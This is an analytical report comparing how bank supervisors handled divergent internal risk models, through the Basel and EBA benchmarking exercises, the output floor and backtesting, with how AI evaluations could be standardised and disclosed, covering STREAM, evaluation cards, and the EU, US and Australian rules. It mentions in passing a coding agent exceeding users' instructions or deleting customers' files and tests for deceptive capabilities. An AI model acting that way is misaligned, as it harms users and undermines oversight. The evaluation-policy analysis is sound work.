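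The Committee also hoped that the prospect of lower capital requirements would encourage banks to measure and manage their risks better. To discourage models built only to please supervisors, it introduced a "use test", which requires a bank to use the model's inputs and methods in its own risk management. IFRS 7 has a similar condition for companies that want to publish VaR.

### Why it later limited them

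By 2013 the Committee was worried that its rules had become too complex and that readers could no longer compare banks' capital ratios. In its discussion paper, it weighed three aims for the rules: they should be simple, respond to differences in risk, and produce comparable results. If results were perfectly comparable, two banks with identical risks would have identical risk-weighted assets, and differences between banks' figures would be proportional to differences in their risks.

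A method that responds closely to risk should make banks' results more comparable, because different risks would get different figures. The Basel Committee accepts this in principle, but warns that results can become less comparable if banks set up their models too differently.

It also separates two meanings of risk sensitivity. A rule is sensitive in advance if it draws fine distinctions, such as a hundred grades of loan instead of one. It is sensitive in hindsight if the banks it rated as risky later fail. Internal models draw much finer distinctions than the 1988 weights, but in some studies of the financial crisis, simpler measures were better at separating the banks that failed or needed state support from those that survived. Tailored AI tests may have the same weakness, because a test can reproduce a product's users and tools in great detail without predicting harm any better.

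Banks also had a reason to distort their models, and supervisors could not easily detect the distortion. A large bank might use hundreds of models, and few supervisors had the expertise to check them.

The Committee asked whether comparability was "fundamentally compatible" with good risk management, which might lead two banks with the same portfolio to use entirely different models.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

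A bank's published risk figure depends on what it holds and how it calculates the risk, and outsiders cannot separate the two. Supervisors can, by asking many banks to assess the same imaginary portfolio. Any differences in their figures must then come from the banks' methods, supervisors' adjustments or mistakes.

In *VAR* (1995), the risk consultant Tanya Beder calculated VaR in eight common ways for each of three hypothetical portfolios. The results for the same portfolio differed significantly and depended heavily on the data, settings and assumptions. Regulators accepted banks' VaR models for capital requirements the following year.

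The Basel Committee ran two exercises of this kind with real banks, mainly to identify which features of the banks' models made their results differ. It also looked at the effect of supervisors, who multiply a model's result by at least 3 and can raise the multiplier if they distrust the model. In the first exercise, which involved 15 banks, these multipliers explained about a quarter of the variation for a diversified portfolio, according to the Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). Supervisors usually kept the multipliers secret, so investors could not have adjusted for them.

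The second exercise ran in June 2013 with 17 banks from nine countries. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports the capital each bank would have needed for two diversified portfolios. The requirements ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million for the simpler portfolio, and from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for the one that included more complex products. For the second portfolio, one bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another for the same holdings.

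The Committee then recalculated the requirements with every multiplier set to 3. The figures below are the standard deviation of the banks' requirements as a percentage of their average.

| Portfolio | With actual multipliers | With every multiplier at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First exercise, diversified | 31% | 23% |
| Second exercise, simpler | 24% | 26% |
| Second exercise, with complex products | 26% | 30% |

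Removing the supervisors' adjustments brought the banks' figures closer together in the first exercise but moved them slightly further apart in the second. There, the typical requirement fell while the highest requirement for each portfolio stayed the same, so the highest came from a bank whose multiplier was already 3. Supervisors seem to have been raising some of the lower figures. The Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation in the second exercise came from banks' modelling choices.

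Banks made different choices on three simple settings: how much price history to use, how to convert a one-day loss to a ten-day loss, and how to read the 99% point from their results. When the Basel Committee applied the same settings to every bank's data, about a third of the variation disappeared. The rest came from the banks' calculations of what the portfolio would have gained or lost on each past day. Similarly, fixing the number of attempts and the scoring rule in an AI test would not remove any differences caused by the harness.

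Banks also disagreed about how much different risks offset each other. For the largest portfolio, their estimates of total risk were between 60% and 87% lower than the sum of the separate risks. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, one bank would report a total of €40 million and another €13 million.

The Committee did not try to decide which bank was right. It wanted some variation to remain because it thought identical models could make the financial system less stable, for example by leading every bank to sell the same assets at once.

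### What the European exercise found

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, repeats the exercise regularly. *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banks that have approved internal models for market risk. The EBA specified 105 financial instruments and combined them into 168 portfolios. The banks entered the positions in their systems on 30 January 2025 and did not change them afterwards.

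Before calculating any risks, the banks reported what each instrument was worth, so that supervisors could find positions that a bank had misunderstood. In the previous exercise, banks had disagreed widely about the value of the currency instruments, mainly because the instructions for entering one type of contract were unclear. After the EBA clarified the instructions, its measure of disagreement fell from 19% to 3%.

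To calculate this measure, the EBA ranks the banks' figures and takes the ones a quarter of the way from the bottom (*Q*₁) and a quarter of the way from the top (*Q*₃):

dispersion = (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) ÷ (*Q*₃ + *Q*₁)

If those two figures were €0.86 million and €1.14 million, the dispersion would be 0.28 ÷ 2.00, or 14%, which was the average for VaR in 2025. The dispersion was larger for two other risk measures. The last column shows each average as the ratio between the two banks' figures.

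| Measure | Risk that it estimates | Average dispersion | *Q*₃ ÷ *Q*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | Ten-day loss, based on recent markets | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed VaR | Ten-day loss, based on a year of severe stress | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge | Loss if borrowers default or their credit ratings change | 43% | 2.5 |

These figures understate the most serious disagreements, because they ignore the top and bottom quarters and the EBA had already removed outliers.

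Dispersion also changes with market conditions. For VaR, it was 18% in the 2020 exercise, 27% in 2021 and 14% in both 2024 and 2025. The EBA attributes the 2021 rise to volatile markets during the pandemic, not to worse models. Banks' estimates may therefore agree least when markets are most volatile.

Supervisors' multipliers again mattered much less than models. Of the 43 banks, 31 had a multiplier above the minimum of 3, and the highest was 5.63. A bank with that multiplier would need 88% more capital than a bank with the same model result and the minimum multiplier. But setting every multiplier to 3 reduced the average dispersion in capital requirements only from 21% to 19%.

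One modelling choice had a much larger effect. Each bank calculates its stressed VaR from a year of past market stress, and 22 of the banks had chosen one that included 2008–2009. The EBA compared the dispersion among those banks with the dispersion among all of them:

| Type of holding | All banks | Banks that used 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 32% | 18% |
| Interest rates | 21% | 14% |
| Foreign exchange | 26% | 11% |
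| Commodities | 21% | 12% |
| Credit | 36% | 29% |
| All types combined | 22% | 10% |

The 22 banks may also have been alike in other ways, but the choice of year probably explains much of the difference. Supervisors could make the results more comparable by prescribing 2008–2009 for everyone, but each bank chooses a year to suit its holdings. A bank with many Greek government bonds would probably have lost more in 2011, so using 2008–2009 would understate its risk.

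Low dispersion does not show that the banks' models are accurate, either. Nobody knows the true VaR of an imaginary portfolio, so the EBA compares each bank's result with the median. A bank far from the median might have the most accurate model.

### How the output floor works

The 2013 discussion paper considered several ways to limit the effect of internal models, including a minimum based on the standard formula. In 2017 the Committee adopted such a minimum, known as the output floor. A bank may still use approved models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standard formula gives.

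Suppose the formula gives three banks the same figure of 100, and their models give 50, 70 and 90. Each bank must use its model's figure or the floor of 72.5, whichever is higher, and hold 8% of the result as capital.

| Bank | Model | Standard formula | Figure used | Capital without floor | Capital with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 72.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| B | 70 | 100 | 72.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
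| C | 90 | 100 | 90 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The floor raises Bank A's capital from 4 to 5.8. It also limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model, because a model can reduce the requirement by at most 27.5% from the formula's level. But with the floor, Banks A and B report the same figure even if B is riskier than A.

A floor can even let a bank hold less capital after taking more risk. Suppose Bank A swaps some assets for others that its model rates as riskier but the formula rates as safer. The model's figure rises from 50 to 65, and the formula's falls from 100 to 90. The floor is now 65.25, so A's required capital falls from 5.8 to 5.2, although its modelled risk has risen by 30%.

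The floor also has to be calculated the same way for every bank. For one class of complex credit products, an earlier floor relied on a supposedly standard charge. In the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise, all ten banks that held such products calculated this charge with a formula that used their own estimates of defaults and losses. The results varied more than those of any internal model, and the Committee warned that floors based on modelled inputs may not reduce variation. A common AI test would have the same problem if each developer could choose its own judge.

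Critics object that floors weaken banks' incentive to measure risk well. Bank A would gain nothing by spending millions on a more accurate model if the floor determined its capital anyway. The Basel Committee accepts that this may happen, but says that banks still need models to set prices and manage risks, and that regulation should not be the only reason to build one.

The reply is convincing for ordinary trading losses, which a bank's shareholders bear, but weaker for extreme losses that spread to creditors and the rest of the financial system. According to the Committee, banks build internal models to maximise shareholders' returns for the risk they take, while supervisors need estimates of those extreme losses. AI developers have similar incentives. A company will want to know if its coding agent deletes customers' files, because customers would leave, but it has less commercial reason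 to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

The incentive does seem to matter. Under new market-risk rules, the EBA expects most EU banks now using internal models to switch to the standard approach, and it dropped the internal-model part of its exercise for 2026. The new rules change much more than the floor, and the banks may keep their models for private use. But if approval for a tailored method is costly and brings little benefit, many firms will probably use the common one.

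### Fixed and flexible templates

The Committee also tried to make banks' published figures easier to compare. In January 2013 it had reported, from a study of large banks' public data, that the banks disclosed too little for investors to tell how much of the variation in their figures reflected real differences in risk. In 2015 it revised its disclosure rules and introduced two kinds of template.

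A fixed template is for figures the Committee considers essential for judging a bank's capital. Every bank fills in the same rows and columns, using the same definitions. A bank may leave out a row that does not apply or add detail, but it must keep the original numbering so that row 5 means the same thing in every report. With a flexible template, a bank may use its own layout if it gives comparable information in equivalent detail.

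Under the 2015 rules, banks reported their highest, average and lowest value at risk (VaR) for the period in a fixed template, and used a flexible template to compare VaR with their actual gains and losses. The fixed template made the figures easy to find, but the models behind them could still differ. One bank could calculate VaR from one year of price history and another from four, and both would enter the result in the same cell.

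The discussion paper had gone further, suggesting that banks publish both their own model's result and the standard formula's, or regularly publish their models' results for a standard hypothetical portfolio. Either option would give readers a common reference point while letting banks keep their own methods.

### Slow adoption

The Committee's standards have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them. The European Union began applying the output floor in January 2025 at 50% and is raising it in steps, to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level, Bank A would need capital of 4.4, compared with 5.8 at 72.5%. The EU has repeatedly postponed the new market-risk rules, and the EBA still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

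The United Kingdom set January 2027 as the start date for its version, with the floor rising gradually. In July 2025 its regulator proposed delaying the new internal-model rules for market risk until 2028.

American regulators published a proposal in July 2023. Banks fiercely opposed it, and in September 2024 the regulators said they would revise it substantially. The largest American banks already had a kind of stricter floor, because a 2010 law led regulators to make them calculate their capital ratios under both the standard and advanced approaches and meet the minimum under each.

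These delays followed an agreement that supervisors reached after years of evidence on how much the results of banks' models differed. AI evaluators have much less evidence of that kind, and their tests change far faster.

### Checking forecasts against events

Bank supervisors can check a VaR model's forecasts against actual results, which is called backtesting. AI evaluators mostly lack this kind of check. Over 250 trading days, a sound model for one-day VaR at 99% should average 2.5 exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the forecast.

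The number of exceptions, days when losses exceed the model's estimate, varies by chance from year to year. If exceptions are independent, a sound model has an 89% chance of producing four or fewer in a year. Under the Committee's traditional rules, a bank with four or fewer exceptions keeps the minimum multiplier of 3, five exceptions raise it to 3.4, and ten or more raise it to 4. A bank that underestimates its risk therefore tends to lose some of the benefit of its low estimate.

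The check can miss a bad model. If losses exceeded a model's forecast on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model would have five exceptions in an average year. But there would still be a 44% chance of four or fewer, and the bank would then keep the minimum multiplier. More years of data would expose the problem, provided the bank did not change the model.

A close equivalent is possible for some AI behaviour. Suppose a developer estimates from tests that its coding agent exceeds a user's instructions in 1% of sessions. If reviewers read 250 randomly chosen sessions after release, they should expect to find 2.5 violations, as in the bank's case. If they found ten, they would have good reason to doubt the test. The developer would have to make a new forecast for each release. The reviewers would also have to recognise the violations, because an agent's mistake may go unnoticed,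 whereas a trading loss appears in a bank's accounts.

Catastrophes are too rare for outsiders to check risk estimates this way. Suppose they watch ten developers for ten years and see no disaster. If each developer had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one each year, the chance of seeing none would be 90%. If the annual risk were ten times as high, the chance of seeing none would still be 37%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate was right.

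Finance has the same problem with its rarest losses. The incremental risk charge estimates a loss that a bank should exceed in only one year in 1,000, so nobody can usefully backtest it. European banks also disagree more on this charge than on any other measure. When banks in the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise recalculated the charge for less extreme losses, the Committee saw no material difference, so the rarity of the losses may not be the direct cause of the disagreement. The banks' assumptions about how often borrowers default, and whether they default together, mattered more, and such assumptions are hard to check when defaults are rare.

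Finance also has the advantage of a common unit, money. A bank can add a $3 million loss on bonds to a $2 million loss on currencies, and a supervisor can require capital to cover the total. AI evaluators have no agreed way to add the harm from a leaked medical record to the harm from useful advice on growing a pathogen. Money can measure a few AI harms, such as losses from fraud, but it is a poor measure of most of the severe ones.

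Without such a unit, a regulator could not easily copy the 72.5% floor, because 72.5% of a score on a hacking test does not represent 72.5% of the danger. The regulator could instead copy the simpler rule behind it and require strong safeguards if either a common test or the developer's own test showed they were needed. A developer could then use its own test to reveal a danger that the common test had missed, but not to avoid safeguards that the common test had shown were needed.

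### One AI system and many evaluators

The hypothetical-portfolio exercise is easier to copy. A developer could give several evaluators the same version of one model and ask each to measure the same capability in its own way. The spread of their scores would show how much the methods matter. The evaluators could then repeat the test with some settings fixed, as the Basel Committee did with its multipliers.

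In this invented example, five teams measure one model's hacking ability:

| Conditions | Scores from the five teams | Range (points) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team's own method | 30, 42, 45, 55, 70 | 40 | 13% |
| Same inference budget | 38, 44, 46, 52, 62 | 24 | 8% |
| Same budget and harness | 44, 46, 47, 49, 52 | 8 | 3% |

The budget accounts for 16 points of the original range and the harness for another 16. A reader who saw two developers report 45 and 55, each using its own method, would then know that the gap was too small to mean much. If the teams had fixed the harness first, the split might have been different, because a budget's effect can depend on the harness.

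If the team that reached 70 scored its runs correctly, it showed what the model can do, so its result is better evidence of danger than the results in the bottom row, which are the most comparable. An exercise on AI capabilities should therefore report the highest sound score as well as the spread. Banks' results differ in this respect, because having the highest VaR does not show that a bank is right. Tests of how often a model misbehaves are closer to the banking case, since there is no reason to prefer the highest score.

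Based on the EBA's experience, the teams could all start by running a few simple tasks with known results and comparing their records, before measuring anything difficult. This would take little effort and would show whether one of them had the wrong model version or had misread the instructions.

Government institutes have already run joint tests through an international network whose members include Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, a trial on a single model led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The three institutes meant it as a proof of concept, to begin working out how to test across borders.

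The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), it was meant to build a better shared way of testing in many languages. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* says the participants wanted to align their approaches.

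The institutes were therefore trying to create a common method, while bank supervisors were measuring how much results differed between the methods banks already used. If several institutes follow an agreed protocol and get similar results, that is evidence that the protocol is reproducible. They would learn little about how much their results would differ if each used its own protocol, which readers of today's system cards need to know.

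The number of teams also limits what a comparison can show. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that three members of the network ran the cybersecurity tests. With three results, readers can see a large disagreement but can rarely identify its cause, because the teams may differ in budget, harness and judge all at once. The Basel Committee considered even its sample of 17 banks too small for firm statistical conclusions about which modelling choices mattered most.

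## Fixing what is disclosed instead of how tests are run

A regulator that cannot find one good test for every system could leave the tests to developers and set rules for their reports. Such rules would not go out of date each time a benchmark became too easy for new models.

A reporting standard specifies what developers disclose about their tests but lets them choose how to run them. A developer could allow a model one attempt at each task or a hundred, as long as the report gave the number, whereas a testing standard would set the number itself. Medicine has used reporting standards for decades, including the CONSORT guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose about a clinical trial.

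### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The team included staff from METR, SecureBio and the research group GovAI, and 23 outside experts commented on it, some of them from AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what the report should contain |
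|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The danger that the test concerns, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budget |
| Model's performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
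| Comparison with people | 5 | Experts' scores, qualifications and working time, or the reason for leaving experts out |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and another three only if a model does.

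Each criterion is worth one point. A report earns half a point for including a stated minimum, and the full point for also including all or most of certain further details. For example, a report that gives a score of 47.3% with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5% earns half a point on uncertainty, and the full point if it adds that the score is an average over ten runs of the whole test. Information that appears only in another document earns nothing, because readers should be able to find all the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies the criteria.

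The grades measure how well a developer describes its tests, so a developer could run a very poor test, describe it perfectly and receive full marks. McCaslin and colleagues accept this and warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They expect a full description to let outside experts recognise a poor test.

### What three developers left out

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published STREAM grades for the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of them graded most of the tests separately, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the grades show what developers disclosed without its guidance.

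Between them, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison and fully satisfied eight, but no developer was consistent. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and only eight of 22 for another. For the other developers' best-described tests, the figures were 11 of 23 for Anthropic and five of 19 for Google DeepMind. These totals show that each company could improve its reports by copying the others, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies because different criteria apply to different tests.

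All three developers failed to meet the same seven criteria. None showed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified which results would have changed its conclusion about danger. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

Missing details about elicitation are the most serious gap for anyone comparing models. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld them to avoid helping attackers or commercial rivals. They also caution that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, that other graders could disagree with their grades, and that reports seem to have become more detailed over time.

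### Who ran the test, and on what terms

STREAM mostly covers the test and the conclusions that developers draw from it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting facts about the evaluators: who they were, who chose and paid them, what access and time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. METR disclosed one such fact, that OpenAI had the right to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

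Few evaluators disclose much of this. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Only three reports included anything about selection and pay, and they mostly described the people recruited to provide human scores. Of the 21 laws and policies the team examined, only two called for evaluators to disclose their access and resources.

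In *EvalCards* (November 2025), Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues propose a summary card meant to be short enough for people without technical training. The card lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method, and has spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They also want developers to provide a clear way to challenge published claims.

A fixed layout makes omissions easy to see. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, they had nothing to enter under safety tests or outside assessments. They also had no metric for six of the model's 11 capability scores.

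Government institutes have begun to give similar advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose a test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The guidance is part of a series by members of the AAIMES Network, an international network of such institutes. The Canadian institute describes its advice as consistent with NIST 800-2, the American standards agency's document on automated benchmark tests, but applicable to other kinds of test as well.

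The Canadian guidance illustrates why evaluators should report uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. The institute supports report templates, including one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but warns that overly rigid rules could discourage new methods or encourage developers to game the rules.

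### What 102,000 published results contain

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined reporting on a much larger scale. In June 2026 their database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They collected them through Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public repository for test results. Some results came from common testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, some from public leaderboards, and some directly from contributors. The team matched the different names that organisations used for the same model or benchmark.

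| What Reuel and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries that lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| Model–benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differed by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

An entry is one combination of model, benchmark and metric. For most tests, the database checked only two fields: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For agent tests, it also checked for the evaluation plan and limits, and every entry lacked them. On 180 model–benchmark pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, developers supplied none of the basic fields and outsiders supplied an average of 16.6%.

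The 96.5% figure could exaggerate the gaps in reporting, because a blank field means only that the setting did not reach the database. The tester may have published it somewhere the software did not read. The figure could also understate the gaps, because many tests cannot be repeated from the two basic fields alone, and the database does not check for other details such as the random seed or the hardware. The finding is good evidence that people who start from public tables of scores usually cannot repeat the tests, but weaker evidence that developers are hiding their settings.

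Good documentation of a benchmark does not ensure good records of its use. MMLU-Pro, a widely used question benchmark, had 26 of the 28 descriptive fields in the database's list, yet 98% of its 5,079 results lacked at least one basic setting.

Some scores differed greatly between organisations. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. However, Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so part of that gap may be because the two organisations tested different sizes.

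The 181 groups are a tiny part of the database and exist only where several organisations happened to report the same measurement, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that half of all AI test results are disputed. Of the about 900 model–benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% had a difference above the threshold.

The threshold also ignores sampling error, which matters most for short tests. Suppose a model always solves ten of 30 problems, never solves another ten, and solves each of the remaining ten half the time. If two organisations each ran this test once in the same way, their scores would differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 percentage points, about half the time. With 1,000 problems in the same proportions, the scores would almost never differ by more than five percentage points.

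The database mainly covers public benchmarks, so it reveals little about the private weapons and hacking tests in system cards, where reporting may be worse. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, argues that claims become less reproducible as they become more consequential. It contrasts ordinary benchmark scores with a developer's conclusion that a model is safe enough, which readers often cannot trace to any method.

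### What disclosure costs

A full report can help attackers, for example by explaining exactly how evaluators got past a model's safeguards. STREAM therefore lets developers leave out hazardous details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The Canadian guidance recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted organisations and for the developer of the system.

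The same arrangement can protect trade secrets, such as a valuable elicitation method. But most readers would then have to trust the independent body's judgement instead of forming their own, and the body would need enough time and expertise to check the details.

Publishing test questions makes it easier for later models to memorise them. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators can then use the withheld questions to detect memorisation. If a model scored 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult withheld ones, it had probably seen some of the published ones before. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single sample question is much less risky than publishing a whole benchmark and would still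 help readers.

Reporting also takes work. Under STREAM, a test that uses a model as judge and includes a human comparison has to meet 18 criteria, and five more apply once to the whole report. A developer with eight such tests would need to give up to 149 answers. McCaslin and colleagues say that many answers need only a few sentences, and their template lets developers give shared details once. This is little extra work for a company that already publishes system cards of more than 200 pages, but it could be a lot for a small outside evaluator.

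Reuel and colleagues designed their system to extract information automatically because, they note, developers have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms. This saves effort, but the system cannot extract settings that nobody recorded.

### When disclosure is not enough

Disclosure can be enough to judge a single claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, but its report shows that the model had one attempt at each task, few tokens and a crude harness. An expert could reject the claim without running another test.

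Comparing two models is harder, because a reader who knows that their tests differed still does not know how much the difference affected the scores. Even a complete description of Starace's harnesses would not have let a reader predict that Claude Opus 4.7 would be far behind GPT-5.5 in one and about level with it in another.

Run-level records, which give the result of every attempt, solve part of this problem. Suppose Developers X and Y use the same 100 tasks. X allows five attempts at each and reports that its model solved 60% of the tasks at least once. Y allows one attempt and reports 45%. X's records show that 200 of its 500 attempts succeeded, or 40%, so Y's model did slightly better per attempt. But if only Y let its model search the web, readers could not use the records to correct for that.

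| Difference between two tests | What a reader needs to adjust for it |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule or number of attempts | The result of every attempt |
| Choice of tasks | Results labelled by task, with enough tasks in common |
| Budget | The tokens used before each success, which allow a comparison at the smaller budget |
| Judge | The model's full answers, so that one judge can grade them all |
| Harness, tools or question format | A new test |

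Every Eval Ever already provides a common format for records of individual attempts as well as overall scores. But the records needed to correct for differences between judges are the hardest to publish. In a test of biological weapons knowledge, the developer may have to keep the model's full answers secret. An independent body could regrade them in private, but the public would see only its conclusions.

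STREAM also grades only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could run ten tests, publish the three most reassuring and receive full marks for those. Even a stricter standard that required developers to list every test they ran would not reveal a danger that nobody had tested for.

One STREAM criterion comes close to requiring the missing experiments. It covers results under alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, which would show how much those settings matter. But a developer that ran no such tests can still earn the full point by explaining why. To let readers compare models from different developers, a regulator would have to require at least one test of each model under shared conditions. This would be a testing standard, and someone would have to choose the conditions and keep them up to date.

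## Who could set and run a common method

Whoever writes a common method needs experts, money, access to unreleased models and a way to make developers follow it. No European or American law yet gives one organisation all of these. Most rules require developers to test their models and report the results, but let them choose the method.

### What the laws fix

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring common methods. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not name any protocols. Until a European standard exists, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

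The European Commission published that code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, with elicitation strong enough to match what likely attackers could achieve. The developer still chooses the tasks, harness and budget. It must send the EU's AI Office a model report that describes how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The public may see only a summary. An official with reports from three developers could see how their methods differ, but would usually have to run new tests to compare the models.

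The code also requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Broadly, the earlier model must have been through a full risk assessment or predate the code, and the developer must know enough about it. Under the code, a developer's own models are treated as meeting that last condition. The new model must not create materially different routes to harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's, and the developer must know of no other difference that would raise the risk.

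This test works only if the developer uses the same method each time. Suppose an earlier model scored 48% on a hacking benchmark with 10 million tokens per task, and a new one scores 47% with one million. The new model might score 60% with the larger budget, but it would look no more capable from the published scores. The code therefore relies on one company's models being comparable with each other, and does little to make results comparable between companies.

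California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets out what large developers must report. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep test records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", but later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

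Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who check developers' work. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Each body would have proposed its own standards, so two certified models might have passed different tests. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it would not specify which tests they must run.

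Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Washington that would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. One legal expert called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, says the FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process.

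Senator Maria Cantwell's plan focuses more on standards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and that government and independent experts would test those systems continuously. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would also legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that the government's plan would require developers to allow independent evaluation and publish safety frameworks, and that a new regulator would enforce the rules.

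| Rule | Status | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | "Standardised" protocols, but no named test |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A report to the regulator and, with exceptions, an outside evaluator |
| California SB 53 | Law | A public report |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | A public report |
| California SB 813 | Introduced in 2025 | A certifying body, which would propose its own standards |
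| California AB 1405 | Introduced in 2025 | Enrolment and conduct of auditors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft | A registered evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | An embedded evaluator |
| Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Standards from NIST, tests and audits |
| Australian plan | Awaiting legislation | Independent evaluation and a published framework |

Only Cantwell's framework assigns a named public body to write standards for these systems, and even those standards might specify what a test must achieve rather than how to run it.

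### The proposal for an industry body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would design and run tests. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates the brokerage firms that fund it, under the supervision of the SEC.

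Leading AI companies would fund the new body, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted independent experts and people from the open-source community on its board. The body would develop the assessment protocols, decide which models were advanced enough to need them, and run its own safety and security tests. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

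Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", as SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis, a model would have to pass it before release in the United States. This common test, with a common pass mark, would go much further than any law now in force.

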